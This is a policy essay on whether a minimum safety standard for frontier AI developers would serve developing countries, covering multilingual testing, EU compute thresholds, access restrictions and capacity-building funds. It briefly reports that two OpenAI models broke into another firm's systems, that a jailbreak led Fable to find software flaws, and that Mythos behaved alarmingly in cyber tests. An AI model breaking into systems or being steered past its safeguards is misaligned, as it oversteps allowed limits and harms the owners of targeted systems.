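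The Scientific Panel reports that advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing in spring 2026. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that specialists regard as among the most secure. The maker of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Such fixes make everyone who installs them safer, but a hospital that runs old software or updates late remains vulnerable, and attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw it repaired.

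Developers also gave only selected organisations access to the models best at finding software flaws, and most of those organisations will be in rich countries. This protects poorer countries from attackers who would otherwise have the models, but it also gives their defenders less help. A poorer country's government could reasonably support strict testing for cyberattack capabilities and still ask that its national response team have access to the defensive tools.

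The argument about pandemics is similar but rests on less evidence. The Panel finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but says the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Distrust can make an outbreak worse. Segun and colleagues recall that during the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, false information led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers.

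The weak institutions that Orembo describes are therefore a reason for developing countries to want tests for model risk. She accepts that the frontier dangers are legitimate concerns but disagrees about priorities, and this reply to her does not settle that. A finance minister may agree that a pandemic would be ruinous and still choose to spend this year's money on fixing welfare software that wrongly cuts people off. But tests that developers pay for take nothing from that budget, so the minister has more reason to ask for additions to the standard than to oppose the tests already in it.

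Defenders of a narrow standard can add that a minimum need not cover every harm. A rule that makes carmakers test their brakes leaves each country to set its own speed limits, and a frontier standard would likewise leave national law to decide when a bank may use AI to refuse a loan. This is a good answer in principle, but it works only where a government can write and enforce such a law. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A narrow standard would leave the other states with little protection from deployment harms until they built their own.

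### What could be added to a developer standard

A new requirement fits a standard for frontier developers if they can carry it out and someone can check that they have. Such requirements can be written for some, but not all, of the harms the rules leave out.

| Harm | Who can do most about it | What a developer standard could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fail in some languages | The developer | Tests in more languages, with results for each |
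| Bias specific to one society, such as caste | The developer, with local testers | Access for those testers |
| Wrong medical translation | The developer and the clinic | A public list of languages tested for medical use |
| Election manipulation | The developer, social media companies and election authorities | Monitoring for misuse in local languages |
| Unfair credit or welfare decisions | The lender or ministry | Very little |
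| Police surveillance | Legislators and courts | Very little |
| Poor conditions for data workers | Employers and labour inspectors | Little, beyond disclosure of suppliers |

Testing in more languages is the easiest addition to justify, because it also helps the drafters, but choosing the languages is difficult. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Panel estimates that over 1,000 have the data and other foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. At the meeting that Digital Watch covered, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton asked how careful local testing could extend to thousands of languages and remain sustainable. A standard could require tests in the languages with the most users and in a changing sample of smaller ones. A fixed list would be cheaper, but developers could train their models to pass only in those languages, and attackers would know to use others. Segun and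 colleagues have proposed test suites for more than 25 African languages, which could supply part of the sample.

Frontier companies set a precedent at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where they promised to share data on how people use AI and to develop multilingual benchmarks, according to Digital Watch. These promises are voluntary, and the benchmarks measure performance. A model can score well by answering fluently in Hausa and still fail to refuse a question about explosives in that language, so a minimum standard would have to test safeguards separately.

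A minimum standard could also include access for evaluators in importing states. Dias reports that access to a closed model can cost a tester thousands of dollars, a fee the developer could waive at little expense. Most tests in local languages only require sending prompts and reading the answers, so developers would not need to share the model's weights for them. The standard would still need rules on who counts as a recognised tester and how testers report their findings, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards could also help attackers. Free access would not cover testers' salaries, which are a matter for capacity building.

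Frontier standards are poorly suited to AI used in credit, welfare and policing. Many of these systems are not frontier models, so a frontier standard would miss them even if its drafters made these uses their main concern. When a lender does build on a frontier model, the model's developer may not know who applied for a loan or why the lender refused it, and it cannot give the applicant a right of appeal, which has to come from national law.

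Governments with weak courts have another tool in their own purchasing, which Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab recommended in New Delhi. A health ministry could refuse to buy a translation system that nobody had tested in its patients' languages, and it would not need a judge to enforce the decision.

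## What the rules would cost countries without frontier developers, and whether they would restrict access

Every test added to a standard for frontier developers costs money, and developing countries want to know whether they would pay for it. Direct costs fall on the companies and governments that have to obey the rules. Countries without frontier developers would face mostly indirect costs, which can reach a country the rules do not cover, for example through higher prices or because it copies the rules into its own law. Losing access to the technology could hurt these countries more than either kind of cost.

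### Compute thresholds and direct costs

Lawmakers often define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate for a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) in the training data. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

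For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer would cross the threshold by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and an error of that size would still leave this model below the threshold. The figures are close to those of Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, whose training compute the research group Epoch AI puts at just under 10^25.

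| Training compute | What it means |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | The EU generally treats the model as general-purpose and requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | The example above |
| 10^25 | The EU presumes "systemic risk" and adds model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| 10^26 | New York's law treats the model as a frontier model |

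A minimum standard for frontier developers would resemble the duties that apply at 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's lower threshold, for models trained with 10^23 operations, covers many more companies. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of training such a model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a well-funded start-up in Lagos or Jakarta could afford. If the start-up sold the model in Europe, it would have to appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that releases its model under a free and open licence does not need the representative or most of the documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a data summary. These duties are a real cost for small firms, but they come from the EU's general rules, and a frontier standard would not add to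 them.

Outside China, few developers in the developing world come near 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025. Over half of all known large models came from the United States and a quarter from China. A chart by Poleg, using Epoch's data up to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

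The United Arab Emirates and India are the most likely exceptions. In 2024 the largest downloadable models were from the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. The institute's Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. *Models Table*, an online list of language models, includes a 105-billion-parameter model released in 2026 by the Indian company Sarvam. If the model used all its parameters for every token, its training would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total, so Sarvam is probably still below that threshold.

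That could change without either country catching up with the leaders, because a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

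The EU can correct this. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it necessary, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. But the developer has to notify the Commission and make its case, which is easier for a company with a legal department in Brussels. A global standard with a fixed threshold would gradually come to cover ordinary developers, including some in developing countries.

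A model can also be dangerous even if it took little compute to train. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the Commission does not count the compute that trained the stronger model. A small company could therefore build a very capable model with well below 10^25. The Commission can still classify such a model as posing systemic risk. A developing country might resent the cost of a similar provision in a global standard, but exempting a dangerous model because it took little compute to train would defeat the standard's purpose.

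### Building on an existing model

Most AI companies in developing countries adapt other people's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on about five trillion more tokens.

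If a company in Addis Ababa trained that model further on a billion tokens of Amharic, it would use 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of the limit. If the company could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit would instead be a third of the relevant EU threshold, still far more than the company would have used.

A company that exceeds the limit normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is too, and the company takes on that category's duties. The Commission says few modifications meet the criterion today but expects more to do so as companies use more compute on them. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

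Another part of the guidelines could impose unexpected duties on exporters. A model developer outside Europe can exclude the EU market in its terms. If another company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A Nairobi start-up selling a tutoring app in Ireland could therefore become responsible for documenting a model that it did not train and whose data it has never seen. It could switch to a different model, but it would have fewer to choose from. A frontier standard doesn't need to work this way, and its drafters could keep the duties with whoever trained the model.

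### How rules reach countries that did not agree to them

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to regulate markets beyond its borders. The effect arises partly because companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, and partly because other governments copy EU law.

Companies are especially likely to use the same safety tests worldwide. A developer tests a model before release and has little reason to prepare an untested version for Bangladesh. OpenAI already uses a single governance framework for California and the EU. Bangladeshi users can benefit from the tests without their parliament passing a law. Product features are easier to vary by country. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act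 from August 2* (2026), but companies could switch off both features elsewhere.

Developers may pass the cost of tests on to customers, though the effect on prices should be small for the largest companies. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion that spent $100 million on testing and reporting could recover the whole amount by raising prices 0.5%, or ten cents on a $20 monthly subscription. A developer with sales of $500 million, the level at which New York's heaviest duties begin, would have to raise prices by 20% to recover the same sum. The smaller developer would probably spend less because it would have fewer models to test, but the example supports part of LaForge's argument that strict rules favour large incumbents. Customers in developing countries could lose more from weaker competition than from the cost of the tests.

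Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law borrows the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk but uses three levels (high, medium and low), and companies classify their own systems. It also creates a fund for AI development and allows supervised trials, so it puts more emphasis on promoting AI than the EU law does. To enforce it, Vietnam needs officials who can tell when a company has classified a high-risk system too low, and who know enough about hospitals and banks to judge how they use these systems.

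Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would ban some uses of AI and put duties on high-risk ones. It goes further than the EU on copyright by requiring developers to pay rights holders for works used in commercial training. It would also give people affected by high-risk systems broad rights to an explanation and human review. Brazil's data protection authority would coordinate the sector regulators. Each regulator would need some staff who understand AI, and the authority would need enough such staff to settle disagreements.

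The EU itself has found this kind of work difficult. Its unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into another firm's systems. The EU has also postponed its rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, almost two years after Vietnam began applying its version.

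A poorer country that copied the whole of EU law could therefore end up with rules that burden honest companies and that nobody enforces against dishonest ones. LaForge similarly argues that reporting duties may suit Brussels but slow down start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília. But Vietnam and Brazil both changed what they borrowed. Most of the burden also comes from rules on how people use AI. A country that copied only the duties on frontier developers, with the same high threshold, would impose them on almost none of its own companies. The danger is that a legislature copies the duties but lowers the threshold, perhaps so that the law applies to somebody.

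Buyers and lenders can also impose rules on countries that never adopted them. A European hospital buying software from an Indian company may demand evidence about the underlying model, because the EU's rules extend to foreign firms that supply its market. The Indian company then has to get the evidence from the model's developer or lose the sale. A frontier standard might even help the company, if it required the developer to publish test results that the company could pass on to customers. A development bank could attach similar conditions to a loan for a digital identity scheme, as these banks already attach environmental conditions to loans for dams. This worry about lenders is plausible but so far not well documented.

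### Pakistan's gatekeeping argument

Costs like these mostly involve money and staff. Pakistan's objection at the Security Council was about access to the technology itself. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix.

Dar worried that a few would set the pace while restrictions held others back. According to Geo News, he added that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, "a handful of companies or capitals" could not be left to decide how to manage them. Restrictions could leave Pakistan further behind even if American officials imposed them out of a sincere fear of a cyberattack.

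The argument's two conditions have opposite effects on the gap. If the leading developers slowed down and nobody restricted the others, developers in other countries would have time to catch up, and the gap would shrink. It would grow if restrictions held those developers back while the leaders continued at full speed. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from the restrictions, so the argument depends on whether safety measures actually cause them.

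#### Restricted release

A developer may release a model to a few customers first, or never release it widely. In June 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available but tightly limited access to Mythos 5, a more advanced model, because of cybersecurity fears, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The company did not need a minimum standard to make this choice.

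Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners the same month, this time at the US government's request. An executive order had just set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. National security was therefore the main reason for OpenAI's restriction. The company could formally have refused, but Sam Altman's public remark that the process was not "optimal" suggests that it would have preferred a different one.

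Both releases kept advanced models from most of the world, rich and poor. The inequality arises when developers choose their partners. A developer that knows the security teams at American banks will find those banks easier to vet than a power company in Karachi, even if the developer doesn't want to exclude Pakistan.

#### Limits by country

The American order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is the clearest case of a government restricting access to frontier models by nationality. It applied even to foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company could not block only foreign citizens at such short notice, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans.

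According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had apparently learned of a jailbreak that got Fable to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. A few days earlier, it had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again, while foreign firms still had to wait. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls and spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

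The government restricted access for national security reasons, but a concern about safeguards prompted it to act. This is the closest case to what Dar described, because a single government responded to a safety finding by banning foreigners. The one difference is that the order treated French and Pakistani users alike, so it separated Americans from everyone else rather than the North from the South.

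Companies also set limits of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by entities in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. It cited legal, regulatory and security risks, and its arguments were largely about national security. No frontier safety law required the decision.

#### Duties on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. These models matter to developing countries because a university or ministry can run a copy on its own computers and adapt it to a local language, and nobody abroad can switch that copy off. The EU exempts openly licensed models from some duties unless they fall into the systemic-risk category.

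No developer is known to have withheld open weights from developing countries because of a frontier safety law. The closest cases had other causes. OpenAI voluntarily postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it a few weeks later, in August. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision, but the main dispute was over the use of personal data to train AI. The Llama 4 terms gave developers in Kenya, outside the EU's rules, better access than developers in Germany.

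A minimum standard could restrict access most through its rules on open-weight models. A developer can monitor customers who use a model through its own servers, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. A standard that required monitoring or recall for every frontier model would therefore in effect ban open-weight ones. Requiring tests before release would restrict access much less, though some models would fail and would not be released openly.

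Under European guidance on the AI Act, the developer of a model that counts as open may check who its users are for safety reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate among them, for example by country of origin. This is only a condition for an exemption, so developers can still keep their models closed. Drafters could use the same principle in a minimum standard.

#### Export controls on chips

Chip controls matter most to countries that want to train models or run them at home. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including most developing countries, while exempting 18 close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

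The United States still restricts chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often imposes such restrictions through private letters telling a company it needs a licence to supply particular customers. The department probably used the same power for its order against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls that order unprecedented because it stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

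The chip controls are also motivated by national security, and the United States can impose them without a frontier standard. Pakistan could fairly reply that the distinction between security controls and safety standards means little to a researcher who cannot buy the chips. But it matters for choosing a remedy, because weakening the safety tests would not make any chips available. The diffusion rule shows that a government can separate allies from other countries without mentioning safety tests.

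### Whether a common standard would widen access

The June order also supports an argument for a common standard. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. A company facing regulation has an interest in arguing this, but Just Security's analysis supports the same conclusion. Unless Washington considers broader safety rules, it may have only private, one-off directives to use.

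Suppose instead that developers and governments had agreed on a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, a deadline for deciding whether a model had passed and a duty to give reasons for the decision. A jailbreak like the one in June would have to meet a published definition before it could stop a release. Foreign governments could check the evidence, and a hospital in Lahore that relied on the model would know when to expect a decision. If testing took 30 days, the hospital would wait as long as everyone else. Developers might also feel safer releasing a model widely once it had passed a test that most governments accepted.

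This benefit depends on terms that no drafter has yet promised. A standard that set tests but did not mention who may use a model afterwards would leave the United States as free as it is now to exclude foreigners. Even if the standard did cover access, the US government would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security. It could also use a common test as a respectable excuse for a restriction it already wanted, though the restriction would be harder to defend in public if the model had passed.

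Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, argue that reliable access would still leave a country dependent. Their example is Europe, which relied on a private company for its best cyber tool and could lose it by a foreign government's decision. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened a programme giving European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Ten days later the American order cut off their access.

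Their remedy is for middle-sized economies to pool chips, energy, data and researchers and build frontier models together. They acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power for AI as the United States, and that nobody has shown that the newest methods of training one model across several sites work at the scale of the largest models. Most developing countries have far less to contribute. For a country such as Malawi, keeping copies of good open-weight models and contracting with more than one supplier would be a more realistic protection, even though open models lag behind the best closed ones.

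Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also want a say in how developers train and oversee their models. They point out that Mythos, the model Europe was anxious to regain, behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July. A common standard could help with this more than they acknowledge. Dar asked for control over both the supply of frontier models and how developers test them. A standard would not give Pakistan control over supply, but it would probably give the country some control over testing if Pakistan helped to write it.

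### How much of the cost claim holds

The claim that a standard would impose direct costs on developing countries is weak if the standard covers only frontier developers. China has companies that would pay, and the United Arab Emirates and India may have some before long, but nearly all other developing countries have none. The claim would become stronger if drafters set a compute threshold and never raised it, so they could offer a date for reviewing the threshold as a small concession.

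A frontier standard would cause only a small part of the indirect costs. Any price increases should be modest unless the standard drives smaller developers out of the market. The larger costs come from laws on how companies and governments use AI, which parliaments in developing countries choose to adopt and can change. These countries have less choice when a foreign customer demands compliance, but publishing the developer's test results would help.

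Countries can lose access suddenly and without being consulted, as the gatekeeping argument holds. But if the claim is that frontier safety laws are the cause, it is so far wrong, because the documented restrictions came from national security decisions or from companies acting on their own judgement. The record is still short, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Pakistan now lacks evidence that these laws restrict access, but it would have some if a developer stopped publishing weights because a law required it to be able to recall them.

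## How capacity building and benefit sharing could be tied to a standard

Weaker safety tests would not give Pakistan better access to frontier models, so it would need another way to get it. Developing countries usually ask for access together with capacity building and benefit sharing, meaning a defined share of what the technology yields. These terms are too vague to put in a standard. Drafters would need to know who pays, what the countries receive and who decides how to spend the money.

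Most of the detailed proposals for capacity building and benefit sharing come from the UN, and they treat this help as separate from frontier safety. They would not require countries to accept a standard to get help, or developers to provide help to comply with one.

| Form of help | Who would pay | What would arrive | Who would decide | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI fund | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | Grants for skills, data, computing and planning | A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | Donors make announcements and pay little |
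| Network of training centres | Host governments and universities | Courses, fellowships, some computing | The member centres | Graduates have no equipment to use, or emigrate |
| Shared computing | The fund, plus users' fees | Time on shared machines | Whoever runs the machines | Chips sit idle or become outdated |
| Shared evaluation | Developers and testing institutes | Test sets, access to models, results | Developers, unless a standard obliges them | Results come late or with the useful parts blacked out |
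| Cheaper model access | Developers | Discounts or free credits | The developer | Prices rise once users depend on the model |
| Technology transfer | Developers, or governments that buy licences | Smaller models, know-how, visiting engineers | The owner and its government | The owner refuses, or hands over something obsolete |

### The global fund

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the fund in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". The body did not promise countries the most advanced chips, which even the richest countries and companies struggle to buy.

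The Advisory Body did not name a sum but thought a fairly modest fund could do a good deal. The money would buy shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. Developers could also pay to use these computers to adapt open models. The fund would pay for high-quality data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build, and for testing tools, so that small developers would not each have to work out how to check a model for safety. Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on the fund's board.

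In July 2025, Secretary-General Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for a capacity-building fund, to be spent over two to four years. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from 0 (hardly any expertise, data or computing) to 4 (able to train large models). The fund would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where a country typically has a national strategy, some computers in a university or ministry and a few trials in health or farming. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

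The UN counts 92 states as least developed, landlocked or small island developing countries. If the fund split $3 billion equally among them over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. With $1 billion, each would get about $2.7 million a year. Those sums would cover a small team, training and rented computing power, but not a large data centre.

All contributions would be voluntary. Besides ordinary grants, Guterres proposed that the big technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That averages about $130 million a year, roughly half of what even the smallest version of the AI fund would spend annually over four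 years. The precedent is also limited because France and other governments required their airlines to collect the charge, whereas a platform could stop donating at any time.

Guterres also suggested bonds like those that finance vaccines through the Gavi alliance. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors lend against the pledges, and the donors' payments repay the investors. The method nearly doubled Gavi's money in its first five years. The United Nations report recommends such bonds for data centres, but they seem a poor fit because donors would still be paying for AI chips long after the chips were obsolete, whereas a vaccine protects a child for years. Bonds would better suit power lines and university buildings, which last longer.

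A third idea is to cancel part of a country's debt if its government spends the same amount on AI. This helps a government that was going to repay, but one that had already stopped paying would have to find new money for the AI spending.

Very little has followed. In September 2025 Guterres said he would soon begin consulting governments and possible funders, according to the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund since, and Guterres leaves office at the end of this month.

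Other schemes do not fill the gap. The UN warned in 2025 that several funding announcements did not identify the source of the money. Even if the fund announced in Kigali covered every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses the basic benefits of AI. China's new cooperation organisation has 10 African and 12 Asian countries among its 29 founding signatories, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It may be a more willing supplier than the UN.

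### The network of training centres

The training network has progressed further. The Advisory Body wanted one or two centres in each region to train officials, lend computing time and data to researchers, and offer fellowships at universities and technology companies. The training would include safety testing. The centres would work on shared projects, because the Advisory Body thought computing, data and skills were of little use if provided separately.

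The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 after almost two years of preparation. Its members come from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's account of the launch (2026). Institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union signed its framework at the ceremony. Germany was the only G7 country represented among the signatories. The members plan joint courses, wider access to computing and data, and academic exchanges.

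A centre at Fudan, in Shanghai, led work on the network's interim secretariat and detailed rules, and organised the preparations with institutions from India and Senegal. A Chinese diplomat at the launch hoped that the network would become a bridge for cooperation within the Global South, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The question of authorship therefore arises here too, with China in the position that the G7 holds for the frontier texts. Members may not mind much, since a country that dislikes a course can decline to send anyone.

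The network would be well suited to training evaluators for a minimum standard. But its members have no right to examine a frontier model, and the training would be wasted if no developer let them do so.

### Computing, evaluation, access and technology

How much computing a country needs depends on what it wants to do. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model. Fourteen such runs would use up nearly all of a $1 billion fund.

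Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the Addis Ababa company's extra training in Amharic (4.2 × 10^20 operations) would take about 290 chip-hours and cost under $900. Ten failed attempts would cost less than $10,000. Collecting a billion tokens of decent Amharic is the expensive part.

The UN's Scientific Panel reached a similar view in November 2026, in a brief published just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrow ones of their own, and that data is the most reusable investment but attracts the least money. The Panel added that countries could avoid many AI risks by taking these routes. That is true of the risks in their own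 systems, but a ministry that runs a small crop-disease model is just as exposed to a cyberattack planned with somebody else's frontier model.

Shared evaluation is the form of help closest to the purpose of a standard. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the same work, stresses test sets made with native speakers, which let a country check how a system performs in its own language. A developer can make a model look good on a public test set by training on the questions, so local testers would need to keep some of their questions secret. They would also need results from tests they cannot run, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Developers could tell them whether the model passed, how it was tested and what the main doubts about the result are, without sharing the dangerous details.

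Money is only part of what is missing. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD members, most of them rich, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before using it. A poorer country could do better than many of them simply by requiring a test before a ministry buys an AI system.

Cheaper access is the easiest benefit for a developer to give. The UN suggests that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. Companies also use low prices to win customers from local competitors, and a school system that has built its lessons around a free model will find it hard to switch when the price goes up. A government could therefore ask for a fixed price over several years and the right to take its data elsewhere. Discounts would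 not help people without an internet connection, who make up about 24% of the world's population according to figures Boechat reports, or a third according to Guterres.

Technology transfer would be the hardest part to agree on. A company might lend engineers, explain how it filters training data or license a smaller model. It will not hand over the weights of its best model, and a safety standard should not require it to.

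### What a regional evaluation centre would cost

The published budgets of national AI safety institutes give an idea of how much such a body costs. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about US$7 million a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024. Britain gave the team that became its institute an initial £100 million.

Suppose an African centre tests models in 25 languages and leaves the most dangerous biological tests to others. Its yearly budget might look like this:

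| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at $80,000 each, including overheads | $3.2 million |
| Native speakers to write and grade tests | 100 part-time reviewers at $10,000 each | $1.0 million |
| Computing and fees for using models | | $1.5 million |
| Offices, security, travel and training | | $1.3 million |
| Total | | $7.0 million |

The salaries are a guess and may be too low to keep people whom foreign companies want to hire, but the total is close to Canada's.

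A $1 billion fund spread over four years would have $250 million a year, and the centre, at $7 million a year, would take 2.8% of that. It would take 0.9% of the annual budget of a $3 billion fund spread over the same period. Five such centres around the world would cost $35 million a year, or 14% of the smaller fund's annual budget and just under 5% of the larger fund's. If each of Africa's 54 countries built its own centre at the same cost, the total would be $378 million a year, which exceeds the smaller fund's entire annual budget.

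A testing centre needs funding for as long as developers release models, but Guterres wants the fund to be temporary, with an exit strategy. A minimum standard could solve this by charging the developers it covers. A fee of 0.1% of sales on a developer with annual sales of $20 billion would raise $20 million, almost enough for three centres. The fee should go into a common pool, because a centre that depended on one company's money might hesitate to fail that company's model. Collecting it would require the consent of the states where developers are based, or of a market as large as the EU. The US government is unlikely to help, given its hostility to global governance of AI, so a voluntary pool or a European fee is more realistic for now.

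### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of states accepting limits in exchange for benefits. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

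The IAEA delivers much of the help through its technical cooperation programme, whose work includes cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. It helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly. The annual target for the programme's fund is roughly €90 million to €100 million, an average of about €650,000 for each of some 150 countries and territories.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. It is unclear how much the benefits contributed, because American protection or the cost of a bomb also kept many states from building one. Receiving the benefits also depends less on giving up nuclear weapons than the word "bargain" suggests. Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, but it still receives technical cooperation because it belongs to the IAEA.

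Developing countries have complained for decades that members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, while contributions to technical cooperation are voluntary. They also object to export controls run by a club of suppliers, which in 2008 made an exception for India, another state outside the treaty, and they point out that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. The AI fund would repeat the first problem if safety duties were binding but contributions to the fund were voluntary.

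The comparison with AI fails mainly because a state that joined the treaty gave up nuclear weapons that it might one day have built, while Malawi has no frontier training runs to give up. It is also easier to supply a hospital with a radiation source that cannot be made into a bomb than to supply a frontier model that can find flaws only in its owner's software.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got a ten-year delay on the main controls. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs, once common in refrigerators, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

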